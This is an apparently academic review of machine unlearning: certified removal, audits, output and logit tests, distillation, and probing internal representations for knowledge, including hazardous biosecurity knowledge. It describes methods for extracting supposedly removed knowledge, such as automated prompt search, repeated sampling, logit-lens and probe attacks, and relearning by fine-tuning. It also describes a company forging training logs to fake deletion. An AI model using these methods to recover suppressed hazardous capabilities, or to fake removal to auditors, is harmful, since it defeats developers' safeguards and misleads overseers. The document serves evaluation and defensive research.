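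Guo and colleagues also cover the lower layers by training them with differential privacy. On a house-number recognition task with $\varepsilon$ around 0.1, this combination reached 71.2% accuracy, while a network trained entirely with differential privacy reached 22.7%. They list models with non-convex losses, which include nearly all neural networks, as an unsolved problem.

### Gaussian certifiability

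*Gaussian Certified Unlearning in High Dimensions* (Pandey, Auddy and colleagues, 2025) points out that much of the early theory also implicitly assumes that a model has far fewer weights than training records. When the two numbers are comparable, the theory's standard assumptions contradict each other, even for a simple form of linear regression.

A Gaussian version of the certificate replaces $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ with a trade-off curve. An adversary receives a set of weights and must decide whether it came from unlearning or from retraining. The method passes if the adversary's trade-off function never drops below the Gaussian curve $G_\mu$, whichever of the two models is treated as the null hypothesis. This must hold for every set of up to $m$ deletions, with high probability over the training data.

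The method is again one Newton step, but this time the developer adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ directly to each weight, and the reference model gets noise from the same distribution. If the two models' weights are a distance $d$ apart before the noise is added, the noisy models are exactly as hard to tell apart as two bell curves with standard deviation 1 and means $d/\sigma$ apart, regardless of the number of weights. If the Newton step always lands within 0.01 of the retrained weights, noise with standard deviation 0.02 on each weight guarantees $\mu = 0.5$.

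Pandey and colleagues prove how much noise is enough when predictions depend on a weighted sum of the inputs, the loss is convex and smooth, the penalty is strongly convex and the data contain few extreme values. Up to logarithmic factors, the standard deviation has to grow like

$$\frac{1}{\mu}\sqrt{\frac{m^3}{n}},$$

where $n$ is the number of training records. Deleting 100 records together therefore takes about 1,000 times as much noise as deleting one. The proof that accuracy survives requires $m$ to grow more slowly than the fourth root of $n$, which is only about 32 for a million records. This is a statement about growth rates and not a literal limit, but it suggests a theory for small numbers of deletions. In simulations of logistic regression with up to 5,000 weights, the extra prediction error shrank as the models grew, while the noise required by an older criterion left it roughly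 constant.

A developer who releases an updated model after each batch of deletions needs a guarantee that covers all the releases together, because an adversary can compare them. Kuang and Xia (2026), in *Minimax Gaussian Mechanisms for Continual Machine Unlearning*, extend the criterion to the whole sequence for models with a fixed number of weights. The $\mu$ values combine as they do for independent scores, so 25 releases at $\mu = 0.2$ give $\mu = 1$ overall. If the developer keeps the old noise and adds a little more each time, the worst-case variance stays about the same as for a single release. Using fresh noise for each release increases that variance by a factor that grows with the number of deleted records.

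### From records to a whole subject

All of this starts with a list of records to delete, and nobody has a list of the records that make up a knowledge of virology. *Distributional Machine Unlearning via Selective Data Removal* (2025) starts with two probability distributions instead: $p_1$, which represents the material to forget, and $p_2$, which represents the material to keep. The developer edits the training data so that its new distribution $p$ satisfies

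$$\mathrm{KL}(p_1 \,\|\, p) \ge \alpha, \qquad \mathrm{KL}(p_2 \,\|\, p) \le \varepsilon.$$

The Kullback–Leibler divergence $\mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p)$ measures how much worse $p$ predicts samples from $q$ than $q$ does. A model that learned $p$ perfectly would therefore predict the unwanted material at least $\alpha$ worse, on average, than the best possible predictor.

*Statistical Unlearning of Distributions* (Pandey and Kulkarni, 2026) restates this with trade-off functions. The edited data must be at least as easy to distinguish from the unwanted material as two bell curves a set distance apart are from each other, and at least as hard to distinguish from the wanted material as two bell curves that are closer together. If those distances are 3 and 0.5 standard deviations, the edited data must have a total variation distance of at least 0.87 from the unwanted material and at most 0.20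 from the wanted material.

By the triangle inequality, these numbers are compatible only if the wanted and unwanted material are at least 0.67 apart to begin with. That seems plausible for virology and cookery, but much less plausible for the virology that helps people make vaccines and the virology that helps them make weapons, which is the case developers worry about.

The definition also gives up part of what makes indistinguishability attractive, because only the requirement to preserve wanted material carries over to every later test. Training is a form of processing, so a model trained on the edited data will stay close to one trained on the wanted material, although the guarantee weakens as the number of training samples grows. But the distance from the unwanted material can shrink or vanish during training.

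Distributional unlearning is still the closest this family comes to defining capability removal, though for now it is mainly a theory of which data to delete. Pandey and Kulkarni work out what is achievable for Gaussian, Poisson and a few other standard distributions, but nobody has done this for text. They also find that two simple deletion procedures, one random and one selective, fall short of what is achievable for those distributions.

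### Indistinguishability as a game

Cryptographers define security through games in which an adversary tries to tell two situations apart, and some researchers have done the same for unlearning. Tu, Hu and Ma (2024), in *Towards Reliable Empirical Machine Unlearning Evaluation*, wanted to fix a common test, the membership inference attack, which is used to infer whether a model was trained on a particular record. Such attacks make mistakes, so even a properly retrained model doesn't always get the best score.

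In their game, a random split divides the data into a retain set, a forget set and an equally large test set that the model never sees. The adversary gets the unlearned model and a supply of records, either all from the forget set or all from the test set, and guesses which. The adversary's advantage is

$$\mathrm{Adv} = \big|\Pr[\text{guess "forget"} \mid \text{forget}] - \Pr[\text{guess "forget"} \mid \text{test}]\big|,$$

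with both probabilities averaged over all possible splits. Suppose that an attack always takes badly spelled records for training data. On one split, the forget set might happen to contain more of them, and the attack would seem to work even on a retrained model. But for each such split there is another with the two sets swapped, so the errors cancel out. Tu and colleagues prove that every adversary has zero advantage against retraining, and that certified removal puts an upper limit on the advantage.

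*Mirror Mirror on the Wall, Have I Forgotten it All?* (Brimhall, Mathew and colleagues, 2025) considers a much stronger adversary, who chooses the training data and the forget set, sees the original model, and knows the training and unlearning algorithms. The adversary then receives two models in random order, one unlearned and one retrained, and has to say which is which. In the white-box version the adversary gets the weights, and in the black-box version they can only query the models. An unlearning method achieves "computational unlearning" if no efficient adversary does noticeably better than a coin toss.

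Brimhall and colleagues tested four methods on ResNet-18, an image classifier, using CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs. The adversary won more than 60% of the time at every size of forget set, and every time when the forget set was a whole class of images. One method, certified deep unlearning, had a mathematical guarantee and an adjustable noise level. The adversary won all 128 trials at each noise level tested.

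One of the two winning strategies added a little noise to the forgotten images and measured how much each model's outputs on them differed from the original model's. The unlearned models' outputs usually differed much less than the retrained models' did. The unlearned models may have retained information about the images, but they had also started from the original weights, while the retrained models started from new random ones. That difference in starting weights is enough to win the game, so the results are stronger evidence that the two kinds of model could be told apart than that the unlearned models had kept anything useful to an attacker.

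The game is also very hard for the developer to win. If training is random and the unlearning method is not, the adversary can run the method on the original model and see which of the two candidates matches the result. The linear method of Guo and colleagues has the same weakness. All its randomness comes from the original training, so someone with the data and the original weights could repeat the Newton step exactly. But in practice, anyone who has the original weights has little reason to attack the unlearned ones.

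Brimhall and colleagues also prove that a developer who relies on differential privacy to pass the black-box game ends up with a model no more useful than an untrained one. To pass, the developer must keep the adversary's advantage over guessing negligible. By comparison, under certified removal with $\varepsilon = 1$ and $\delta = 0$, an adversary who sees one model, equally likely to be the unlearned or the retrained one, can identify which it is up to 73% of the time.

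### Audits

A proof of certified removal can contain a mistake, and so can the code that implements the removal method, so an audit checks the guarantee by attacking the model. If $\delta = 0$ and an attack flags 40% of unlearned models but 2% of retrained ones, the definition requires $0.40 \le e^{\varepsilon} \times 0.02$, so $\varepsilon$ must be at least $\ln 20$, or about 3. A developer who claimed $\varepsilon = 1$ would be wrong, subject to sampling error.

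Sarmasarkar, Koloskova and Koyejo (2026), in *Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms*, built a more efficient version. They divide some of the data into batches, choose about half the batches at random, train a model on those and the retain set, and unlearn the chosen batches. The auditor sees only the unlearned model and guesses which batches it once contained, but may skip uncertain ones. If unlearning were perfect, about half the auditor's guesses would be right. After several runs, a theorem for the case $\delta = 0$ converts the average or median number of correct guesses into a lower bound on $\varepsilon$, at a chosen level of confidence. The auditor also knows the initial weights and the order of the training data, and the reference procedure may use the same ones, so ancestry matters less than in the experiments of Brimhall and colleagues.

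On images and Shakespeare text, methods with proofs had very small lower bounds on $\varepsilon$, consistent with their guarantees. Methods without proofs, including gradient ascent and fine-tuning on the retain set, often had lower bounds above 50 or 60. An $\varepsilon$ of 50 gives no protection, because it lets some outcome be about $5 \times 10^{21}$ times as likely after unlearning as after retraining.

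The small bounds don't prove that the certified methods work, because a stronger attack might raise them. A result of "at least 0.1" is compatible with a true value of 0.1 or 40. The number of batches also limits how large a bound the audit can report. An audit is therefore a screening test, even though its result has the same units as a certificate's.

### What the weights cannot prove

Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021) argue in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* that inspecting a model's final weights cannot prove that unlearning took place. Models usually learn from small batches of records, and each update depends only on the average of the adjustments computed from the records in a batch. Different batches can produce almost the same average. A company that wants to avoid deleting a record can therefore replace each batch in its training log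 that contains the record with one that doesn't but gives nearly the same update. The new log leads to the same final weights and does not include the record.

Thudi and colleagues call this forging. If unlearning requires only that the weights *could* have come from training without the record, the company has finished unlearning without changing anything. The forged log may also satisfy an inspector who recomputes each step, because the inspector has to tolerate small numerical errors between machines. A stricter inspector might catch a particular forgery. Thudi and colleagues conclude that a company can only prove that it ran a suitable algorithm, and that even certified methods need someone to check this.

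This argument means that nobody can verify certified removal just by inspecting a downloaded model. It doesn't defeat certified removal itself, which is a claim about a procedure and the distribution of models it produces. The argument seems more damaging for privacy than for hazardous capabilities. Different training histories can produce the same weights, so the weights may not show whether a company used somebody's medical record. But they do determine whether a model can explain how to culture a virus, so forging a training log wouldn't help a developer whose model still gives the explanation.

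Companies can manufacture other kinds of evidence too. *Widen the Gap, Hide the Gap* (Tiwary, Srivastava and Prathosh, 2026) proposes that a provider show users how much less probable their deleted text is under the unlearned model than under the original. The provider trains the unlearned model to make this gap large. When a user asks a question, the *original* model drafts the answer, and the system rejects drafts for which the gap is too large. With eleven unlearning methods, this system matched a retrained model on the paper's measures of auditability and leakage. But it still contains the original model, and this is a strong argument for certificates that cover the weights, because anyone who stole the whole system would get everything it was supposed to have forgotten.

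### Objections

The most practical objection is that nobody can issue such a certificate for a large language model. *Unlearning in LLMs* (2026), a survey, finds no formal guarantee that is practical at that scale. Sarmasarkar and colleagues mention a few recent methods with proofs for non-convex losses, but their own tests used image and text tasks far smaller than a modern chatbot's training. A developer could remove records exactly by splitting the training data among several models and retraining only the affected one, but the combined model usually performs worse.

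Some researchers accept weaker guarantees. *Behavioral Guarantees for Proxy Based Unlearning* (Dine and Furon, 2026) bounds the average difference between a classifier's outputs and those of an ideal retrained one. But an average difference of 0.01 could come from a difference of 10 on one input in a thousand and none on the rest, and those few inputs might be the ones that involve the forgotten material. Supporters of the strict view can fairly reply that a guarantee shouldn't be certified on weaker evidence just because it is hard to prove. Developers who can't give the strict guarantee can still run tests and describe them as screens.

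A more serious objection is that a capability is not a list of records, and distributional unlearning addresses only part of this objection. Relevant passages may be scattered over millions of documents, and the noise in the theorem of Pandey and colleagues grows with the number of deletions to the power of 1.5. Even exact retraining may not help. Pandey and Kulkarni note that language models can still reproduce a text after developers remove its source document, because parts of it appear elsewhere in the data. A retrained model could also infer a deleted fact from related ones. Either model would qualify for a perfect certificate with $\varepsilon = 0$ but could still answer the dangerous question.

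If the reference model still has the capability, the developer chose the wrong forget set, because matching a model that learned the capability doesn't amount to removing it. Most of the difficulty then lies in choosing the reference, and the theorems don't help with that.

Finally, a model can be safe without resembling a retrained one. If a developer made the reference model print "I have been edited" after every answer, the model would fail every definition in this family, even though the change would give it no new knowledge. Guo and colleagues call their condition very strong and say that weaker ones may be enough in practice.

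For personal data, the strictness has a purpose. Tiwary and colleagues observe that signs of a deletion reveal that a person's data were there and that the person asked for their removal. But a developer who removes virology from a model will probably announce it. This developer only needs to ensure that an attacker gains nothing from having the unlearned model instead of the reference model, and Le Cam deficiency measures that gain. The printed message doesn't increase the deficiency, because anyone with the reference model could add the message themselves. Requiring a small deficiency instead of indistinguishability would keep the best part of this view, its coverage of every later use of the weights, and drop a requirement that safety doesn't need. Nobody knows how to prove either property for a large language model.

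## The view that tests of outputs and logits are enough

Most people who use a commercial AI model can only send prompts and read the replies. If no prompt can get a piece of knowledge out of the model, these users can't misuse that knowledge, even if it remains in the weights. A developer who keeps the weights private could therefore certify the model against these users without proving anything about the weights.

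Shah and colleagues make a practical argument of this kind. Their gold standard for suppressing a capability is that restoring it should be about as hard as creating it in a model that never had it. They note that researchers dispute whether any unlearning method removes knowledge from the weights. But they argue that making a capability harder to restore still reduces risk, particularly for closed models, whose weights stay with the developer. Some people who would misuse a model if it took five minutes will give up if it takes a week.

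A closed model also lets the developer respond to attacks. Shah and colleagues describe monitoring systems that look for attempted misuse, then end the conversation or switch the user to a weaker model. Someone who sends thousands of strange prompts about viruses is likely to attract attention. If a new method of extracting knowledge becomes public, the developer can update the model for everyone, whereas nobody can recall weights that people have already downloaded. A test of outputs therefore only has to show that extraction takes more effort than the rest of the system allows, not that it is impossible.

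Outsiders can also repeat these tests. Anyone with an account can send prompts, while testing the weights requires published weights or the developer's cooperation.

### From direct questions to candidate scores

In the weakest test, testers ask the model a direct question and read one reply. They usually use greedy decoding, in which the model picks the most probable token at every step. The same question then always gets the same reply, so the test is easy to reproduce, but it doesn't show less probable replies the model could give.

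A tester can also rephrase the question, or have a program search for a phrasing that works. *REBEL* (Rybak, Batorski and colleagues, 2026) used one language model to write variations on a question and another to score how much each reply revealed. It based each new round on the most successful prompts so far, and tried up to 4,220 prompts per question. It tested models on TOFU, a benchmark of questions about invented authors, so a model can learn the answers only from the benchmark's own training data.

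The table shows how often at least one reply revealed the answer, for four of the unlearning methods tested. GradDiff combines gradient ascent with ordinary training on the retain set. NPO (negative preference optimisation) is a more stable variant of gradient ascent, and SimNPO is a simplified version of NPO. IdkDPO trains the model to prefer replies such as "I don't know".

| Unlearning method | Direct question | 1,000 samples | Prompt search |
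|---|---|---|---|
| GradDiff | 0% | 1.75% | 8.25% |
| IdkDPO | 0% | 4.75% | 22% |
| NPO | 4.75% | 18.75% | 36.25% |
| SimNPO | 2% | 45.25% | 60% |

A developer who asked only direct questions would have given the IdkDPO model a perfect score. However, the model writing the search's prompts could see the hidden answer, which a real attacker usually can't. It could have put hints in a prompt or steered the conversation until the IdkDPO model guessed correctly. Running the same search on a model that never saw the facts would show how much of the 22% comes from retained knowledge.

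Repeated sampling keeps the question fixed and asks it many times. Models normally sample their replies at random, so rare answers sometimes appear. Suppose the model gives the forgotten answer 1% of the time. Each reply misses it with probability 0.99, and 100 independent replies all miss it with probability $0.99^{100}$, or about 0.37. The chance of seeing the answer at least once is therefore

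$$1 - 0.99^{100} \approx 0.63.$$

With 300 replies, the chance rises to about 95%. But if an answer has a 3% chance of appearing in each reply, a tester who samples 100 replies will still miss it about 5% of the time, so not seeing it in 100 replies doesn't rule out a leak rate of nearly 3%.

Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2025), in *Leak@k*, turned this into a standard measure. Leak@$k$ is the expected score of the most revealing reply among $k$ samples. If each reply either leaks the answer or doesn't, this is simply the chance of at least one leak. To estimate it, the tester draws $n$ replies, counts the $c$ that leak, and calculates

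$$1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k},$$

which is the share of all possible batches of $k$ replies that contain a leak. If one reply in 200 leaks, for example, half of all batches of 100 contain it, so the estimate is 50%. Using all 200 replies gives a steadier estimate than drawing a single batch of 100.

In one example, Reisizadeh and colleagues asked three unlearned models about a news story in which a Polish bus route to the seaside town of Hel was being renumbered from 666 to 669. Asked for the new number under greedy decoding, all three models produced unrelated text. But when the researchers drew 64 random replies from each model, all three gave 669 at least once.

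A model retrained without the story also produced 669. The question mentions route 666, so 669 isn't hard to guess in 64 tries. The results on TOFU show the same problem on a larger scale. As the number of samples rose from 1 to 128, the leak score rose from 21% to 75% for a model unlearned with NPO, and from 17% to 62% for a model retrained without the forgotten authors. Most of the increase therefore seems to reflect guessing. The unlearned model did leak more than the retrained one, by 4 percentage points with one sample and 12 with 128, and that gap is better evidence of retained knowledge than the 75% score.

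Reisizadeh and colleagues also developed an unlearning method that repeatedly samples the model and adds the leaked replies to the forget set. It reduced the score at 128 samples to 4%, far below the retrained model's 62%. That is a good result for a developer who wants to keep the answers from customers. But a model that gives the right answer much less often than one that never learned it may still contain the answer, unless it has stopped guessing.

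Even when the right answer appears, the attacker has to recognise it. Patil, Hase and Bansal (2023), in *Can Sensitive Information Be Deleted From LLMs?*, count an attack as successful if the answer is anywhere in a list of limited length, and they give three situations where this makes sense. A thief can try every password on the list, a harasser can write to every email address, and someone who asked a company to delete their work address would not be satisfied if it still appeared on the list. For a laboratory procedure, each wrong candidate might take weeks to test, so a 63% chance that the right one appears somewhere among 100 replies is much less useful to an attacker.

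A provider can also make rare answers harder to reach. Under a common setting called top-p, the model chooses only among the most probable tokens, just enough of them to make up a set share of the total probability. When Reisizadeh and colleagues set that share to 20%, leakage on TOFU stayed nearly constant however many samples they drew. A provider that fixes a share this low for all its customers makes repeated sampling much less effective. But the setting doesn't change the weights, so a certificate that relies on it covers only access through the provider's interface.

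A tester who can see logits can check for a rare answer more efficiently than by sampling. The tester can list the possible answers, run the model on each one, and multiply the probabilities it assigns to that answer's tokens. This measures the probability of "Ottawa" directly, even if it is one in a million and would almost never appear in 100 samples. But the tester has to know which answers to score, and a developer might have deliberately lowered the scores of the known ones. Picking an answer from a list may also be easier than producing it.

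Low candidate scores can have other causes too. Reisizadeh and colleagues tested a model unlearned with NPO on the biosecurity questions in WMDP. Its accuracy was about 26%, close to random guessing, however many samples they drew. When they added a fifth option, "Sorry, I don't know the answer", the model chose it more than 90% of the time. When they removed the options and asked for free text, it wrote gibberish. The model could no longer handle these questions, so its 26% accuracy is weak evidence that the knowledge was gone.

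High scores can mislead as well. Rybak and colleagues ran their prompt search on 100 of the biosecurity questions, keeping the prompts that made the model give a higher probability to the correct letter. This raised one model's accuracy from 32% to 93%. But there are only four letters, and among thousands of prompts some may push the model towards "B" whatever the question is. One could check this by aiming the same search at a wrong letter. If that succeeded just as often, the 93% would not be evidence that the model knows biology. The search doesn't always succeed, since it raised two other models only to 31% and 33%, but without the wrong-letter check it's hard to know how much of the increase reflects knowledge.

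### The logit lens

A language model passes text through a stack of layers. After each layer it holds a list of numbers for every token, known as the hidden state. At the end it multiplies the last hidden state $h_L$ by an output matrix $W$ to get the logits. The logit lens applies the same matrix earlier, to the hidden state after some intermediate layer $\ell$:

$$\text{logits}_\ell = W h_\ell.$$

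Models tend to build up an answer over many layers. If an edit changes only the later steps, the intermediate logits might still favour "Spain" when the final ones don't. Unlike a probe, the lens needs no training, because the model already contains the matrix.

This test produces logits, but it requires access to the model's activations. A customer who sees only the final outputs can't run it, so a certificate that covers only such customers doesn't have to include it.

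Patil and colleagues used the lens in 2023, in some of the first experiments on whether editing a model really deletes a fact. They used existing editing methods to delete one fact at a time from two open models, GPT-J and Llama-2. With a list of 20 candidates, the lens recovered the deleted answer 38% of the time. An attack that only rephrased the question automatically, without access to the activations, succeeded 29% of the time.

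They then extended the edit to also remove the answer from the intermediate layers. This cut the lens's success rate from 38% to 2.4%, but the defences did worse against attacks they weren't designed for. Training the edit on many phrasings of the question didn't help against rephrasing unless the edit was strong enough to damage other knowledge.

The lens recovers much less from models edited with some newer methods. Dang, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond forgetting*, tested two relatives of RMU on Zephyr-7B, layer by layer. One method adds a fixed vector to the activations on hazardous text, and the other removes the part of those activations along a chosen direction. Models edited by the first method resisted the lens at every layer, while those edited by the second were vulnerable at the middle layers.

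The clean result for the first method is weak evidence about what those models still contained. The original model answered 63.9% of the biosecurity questions correctly. One model edited with a random vector scored 26.8%, and the lens at the last layer gave the same score. Dang and colleagues then ran three tests that change the model: training it on five texts from the forget set, deleting the weights most responsible for the forgetting, and cancelling the direction in which unlearning had shifted the activations. Accuracy rose to between 57% and 63%. Five texts can't teach a model that much biology, so it must already have contained nearly all of the recovered knowledge.

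The logit lens missed the answer because the output matrix can only decode an answer that is encoded the way the last layer would normally encode it. An edit like RMU can change that encoding without removing the information.

### Matching the outputs without removing the capability

A model can do so well on output tests that its logits practically match the reference model's. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) deliberately created this case in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, using small models they trained from scratch.

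In one experiment, the capability to remove was Korean. The original 100-million-parameter model was trained on about a billion tokens each of English and Korean. The reference model had the same design but was trained only on the English. In another experiment, the capability to remove was multiplication and division. The models had 300 million parameters, and the reference model was trained only on addition, subtraction and English text.

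Lee and colleagues then trained the original model to copy the reference model's output probabilities, on the forget material as well as the rest, until the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two was close to zero. They trained a second student the same way, but from random weights. Both students gave nearly the same outputs as the reference model, although only the first had ever learned Korean.

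Finally, they trained both students and the reference model on the forget material for 500 steps, or about eight million tokens of Korean in the language experiment. They repeated this with ten learning rates and recorded the best result for the attacker at each point. The student that had started as the original model learned Korean quickly, while the one that had started from random weights learned it about as slowly as the reference model. The same happened with multiplication and division, and the gap appeared at every learning rate.

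An auditor who compared only outputs on such texts would have rated both students the same. But the starting weights still made a large difference to anyone who could train the model, so matching the reference model's outputs is not enough to show that a capability was removed.

A divergence close to zero on ordinary text doesn't guarantee identical replies to every strange prompt, so a determined tester might have found prompts that separate the two students. The student that started as the original model had also trained for longer, which could have helped it learn new material in general. That seems unlikely to explain the whole difference, but Lee and colleagues' comparison doesn't rule out that it contributed.

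On the texts that Lee and colleagues used, a model that could once use Korean behaved almost exactly like one that never could, so a customer who can only send similar prompts to a closed model would gain very little from the difference. The difference becomes a problem when someone other than the developer can train the model. This can happen if the developer publishes the weights, a thief copies them, or a fine-tuning service lets customers train a closed model on their own data. Shah and colleagues warn that even harmless-looking training data can remove a model's safeguards. To put an upper limit on the risk, they recommend testing a version of the model whose capabilities are not suppressed.

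### Distillation as a way to remove a capability

The slow student also suggests a method of removal. Training one model to copy another's outputs is called distillation, and developers already use it to make smaller models that are cheaper to run. Lee and colleagues propose unlearning first, by any ordinary method, and then distilling the result into a model with random weights. This doesn't require the reference model used in the previous experiment.

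They tried it with three unlearning methods: GradDiff, RMU and MaxEnt, which trains the model to spread its probability evenly over all tokens on the forget set. Each student resisted relearning better than its teacher, and sometimes almost as well as the reference model. The least impressive student came from RMU in the arithmetic experiment. The RMU teacher still solved 6.8% of the multiplication and division problems and only 62% of the addition and subtraction problems, compared with 1.3% and 80% for the MaxEnt teacher.

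Distillation makes output tests more valuable, because a student that starts from random weights learns from the teacher only through its outputs. In Blackwell's terms, the student's weights are a garbling of those outputs and the texts used for distillation, so they can't contain a fact that neither contains. But the student copies the teacher's full probabilities over a huge number of tokens, including answers that the teacher would give only 1% of the time. Asking the teacher direct questions is therefore a poor check before distillation. It's better to measure the probability that the teacher gives each candidate answer.

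The main drawback is the cost, since the student has to learn everything from the beginning. Lee and colleagues developed a cheaper version called UNDO, which starts the student from a damaged copy of the unlearned model:

$$\theta_{\text{start}} = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{unlearned}} + \alpha\beta N.$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the weights, $N$ is random noise, $\alpha$ sets how much of the old weights to replace, and $\beta$ scales the noise. Distillation then repairs the damage. A larger $\alpha$ makes the capability harder to relearn but makes the repair take longer. At its strongest setting, UNDO was as robust as retraining without the forget set, used 60–80% as much computation, and needed labels for only 0.01% of the training data.

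The results were weaker on Gemma-2-2B, an existing model with about two billion weights, where the aim was to remove the hazardous knowledge in WMDP. UNDO slowed relearning but lowered the model's score on a test of general knowledge by nearly five percentage points, and other methods had a similar trade-off. Lee and colleagues used a mild setting, $\alpha = 0.25$, because the model didn't recover from more damage. At $\alpha = 0.6$, it scored 25% on general knowledge, the same as random guessing. They attribute this to the small amount of repair training, which used only 0.015% as much text as the model's original training. The explanation is plausible, and a large company could pay for far more repair, but they haven't shown that the method would then work on a model of this kind.

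Lee and colleagues expect the expense to be justified "when robust capability removal is critical", so cheaper suppression may be enough under other threat models. A company that serves a closed model and offers no fine-tuning might reasonably rely on suppression alone. Its certificate should state the interface, sampling settings and number of attempts it covers, and would no longer protect anyone once the weights were public.

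## The view that internal representations must be probed

Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, asked three unlearned models what year the television presenter Paul O'Grady hosted a stag party for Elton John and David Furnish. The models answered 2004, 2001 and 2000. The correct answer was 2005, which came from a news story they had supposedly forgotten. The researchers then trained a probe to turn the activations three layers before the end into text. For the same question, the probe produced 2005 for every model.

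Someone with the weights could have got the answer from these models, even though a customer who asked them directly would have learned nothing. Supporters of probing therefore argue that an auditor should look for knowledge in the activations instead of hoping to find a prompt that elicits it.

### How outputs can hide what activations contain

The output matrix $W$ turns the final hidden state $R$ into logits, and only the differences between logits affect the model's probabilities. If moving $R$ in some direction $v$ raises every logit by the same amount, the output doesn't change. A model could store the year of the party along $v$, where it would not affect any reply but anyone who inspected $R$ could find it.

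Reisizadeh and colleagues prove a version of this that allows small differences. Suppose that moving one unit along $v$ changes all the logits by the same amount, give or take $\varepsilon$. Under some assumptions about noise, the next token then carries at most

$$\varepsilon^2 \, \mathrm{Var}(\mu_S)$$

of information about the answer $S$, where $\mu_S$ is the average position of $R$ along $v$ when the answer is $S$. Changing $W$ can reduce this limit to zero without affecting how much $R$ contains. The theorem only proves that this can happen, not that real unlearning methods do it.

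Gao, Unal and colleagues (2026), in *An Illusion of Unlearning?*, give more direct evidence from image classifiers. They restricted standard unlearning methods to the last layer, and the models did about as well on output tests as when the methods could change the whole network. The activations feeding the last layer were unchanged, so unlearning had removed nothing from them.

Vanagas, Mačijauskas and Lopata (2026), in *Capability-Gated Language Models*, define what a certificate based on probes would promise. Let $P$ be a family of probes, $\alpha$ the accuracy of random guessing and $\delta$ a small tolerance. The model passes if

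$$\sup_{p \in P} \mathrm{acc}(p) \le \alpha + \delta,$$

so that no probe in the family does much better than chance. If $P$ includes the model's own output layer, a model that passes must also score at most $\alpha + \delta$ when someone asks it the same questions directly. The reverse isn't true, as the stag party shows. For a fixed set of questions, a certificate of this kind therefore covers the output test and a good deal more. But a jailbreak is a different input and produces different activations, so it could bring out knowledge that the probes had no chance to find.

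### Training and testing a probe

To build a probe, an auditor runs the model on many inputs, records the activations at one layer, and pairs each recording with a label, such as the correct option in a multiple-choice question. The auditor then fits a small predictor to some of these pairs and tests it on the rest. For a yes/no label, the usual choice is logistic regression, which takes a weighted sum of the activations $h$ and converts it into a probability:

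$$\Pr(\text{yes} \mid h) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot h + b)}}.$$

If a probe answers a balanced yes/no question correctly on 90% of new examples, the activations must contain at least 0.53 bits of information about the answer, out of a maximum of 1 bit. If a probe fails, that doesn't set an upper limit on how much information the activations contain.

High accuracy can have other causes, however, and *Probe-Geometry Alignment* shows how many controls it can take to rule them out. Its probes are used to detect signs that a model has memorised a text, such as the MIT software licence. Any probe can distinguish one licence from a paraphrase by the wording alone, so the researchers fit each probe to several memorised texts and their paraphrases, then test it on a text that was not used in the fitting.

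A probe can also be reliably wrong. After the researchers trained one model to hide this kind of signal, a new probe at the last layer misclassified every test text. Reversing the probe's answers would give 100% accuracy, so the signal is still present even though a score of 0% looks like perfect erasure. The researchers recommend reporting the accuracy or one minus the accuracy, whichever is larger. With this correction, even a useless probe scores somewhat above 50%.

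An auditor can run a control with random labels by shuffling the training labels and fitting the probe again. Any success must then come from luck or from a flaw in the test. Luck can produce high accuracy when the forget set is small and the auditor reports only the best layer. On Pythia-70M, a very small language model, the best of five layers reached a corrected accuracy of 93% with shuffled labels in about one trial out of twenty. Without this control, an auditor might have mistaken 93% for strong evidence.

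Shuffling can't rule out that the two groups of texts differ in some way unrelated to memorisation. The researchers therefore tested whether probes could separate two sets of paraphrases, neither of which had been memorised. In the middle layers of Mistral-7B, the probes were right about 80% of the time, so 80% is a fairer baseline there than 50%. On Pythia-70M, probes did 32 percentage points better on memorised texts than on this control, averaged over the layers. In a copy of the network with random weights, which had memorised nothing, the difference was still 19 points. That difference was largest in the first layer and vanished by the last, while the trained model's peaked in the middle.

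### Usable information

Mutual information measures what a decoder with unlimited computing power could learn from the activations, and a linear probe is far weaker than that. Usable information, or $\mathcal{V}$-information, counts only what the decoders in a chosen family $\mathcal{V}$ can extract:

$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(X \to Y) = H(Y) - \inf_{f \in \mathcal{V}} \mathbb{E}\big[-\log_2 f(Y \mid X)\big].$$

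Here $H(Y)$ is the uncertainty about the label before anyone looks at the activations $X$, and $f(Y \mid X)$ is the probability that a decoder gives to the correct label. The last term is the average penalty of the best decoder in the family. If $\mathcal{V}$ contains every possible decoder, the whole expression equals ordinary mutual information. A smaller family can lower this value but not raise it.

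Suppose one activation, $x$, is 0 when the answer is "no", and either $+1$ or $-1$, with equal probability, when the answer is "yes". If both answers are equally common, $x$ contains 1 bit of information, because it always determines the answer. But logistic regression can only give a probability that rises or falls steadily with $x$. Raising the probability of "yes" at $+1$ lowers it at $-1$, so its best prediction is 50% every time, and the usable information is zero.

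Now suppose the next layer squares $x$. Every "yes" becomes 1 and every "no" stays at 0, so logistic regression can separate them perfectly and the usable information rises to 1 bit. Squaring put the information in a form the probe could use, but added no information, since processing can never raise mutual information.

This is why auditors probe every layer, including layers whose activations depend entirely on earlier ones. It also means a developer can lower usable information without removing anything, by putting the activations into a form the auditor's probes can't decode. An attacker who works out the form can reverse this.

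The results for RMU depend heavily on the probe. Li and colleagues found that linear probes that picked an answer letter did only slightly better than chance on RMU models. Reisizadeh and colleagues trained probes to write out answers to the biosecurity questions, and recovered substantially more from an RMU model than from models unlearned with NPO or SimNPO. RMU had looked better in the multiple-choice test because its accuracy was lower, at 31% against about 42% for the other two.

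These probes are as large as the model's output matrix, which in Zephyr-7B has about 131 million weights. The researchers trained them on 80% of the forget set's questions and tested them on the other 20%. A probe that large might learn some biology from its training answers, so the most informative comparison would be with the same probe on a model that never learned the material.

### Comparing a model before and after unlearning

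Goel and colleagues built usable information into an audit. For each text, they take the representation $B$ from the original model and $U$ from the unlearned one, and ask what each reveals about a label $Y$, which is 1 if the text belongs to the forget set and 0 otherwise. They split the information in the original model into two parts:

$$I(Y;B) = I_{\text{unique}} + I_{\text{redundant}}.$$

The unique part, which they call unlearned knowledge, is in $B$ but not in $U$. The redundant part, which they call residual knowledge, is in both. To estimate the redundant part, they fit one logistic regression to $B$ and another to $U$, and require the two to make the same predictions. The better the predictions under this constraint, the more information the two representations share.

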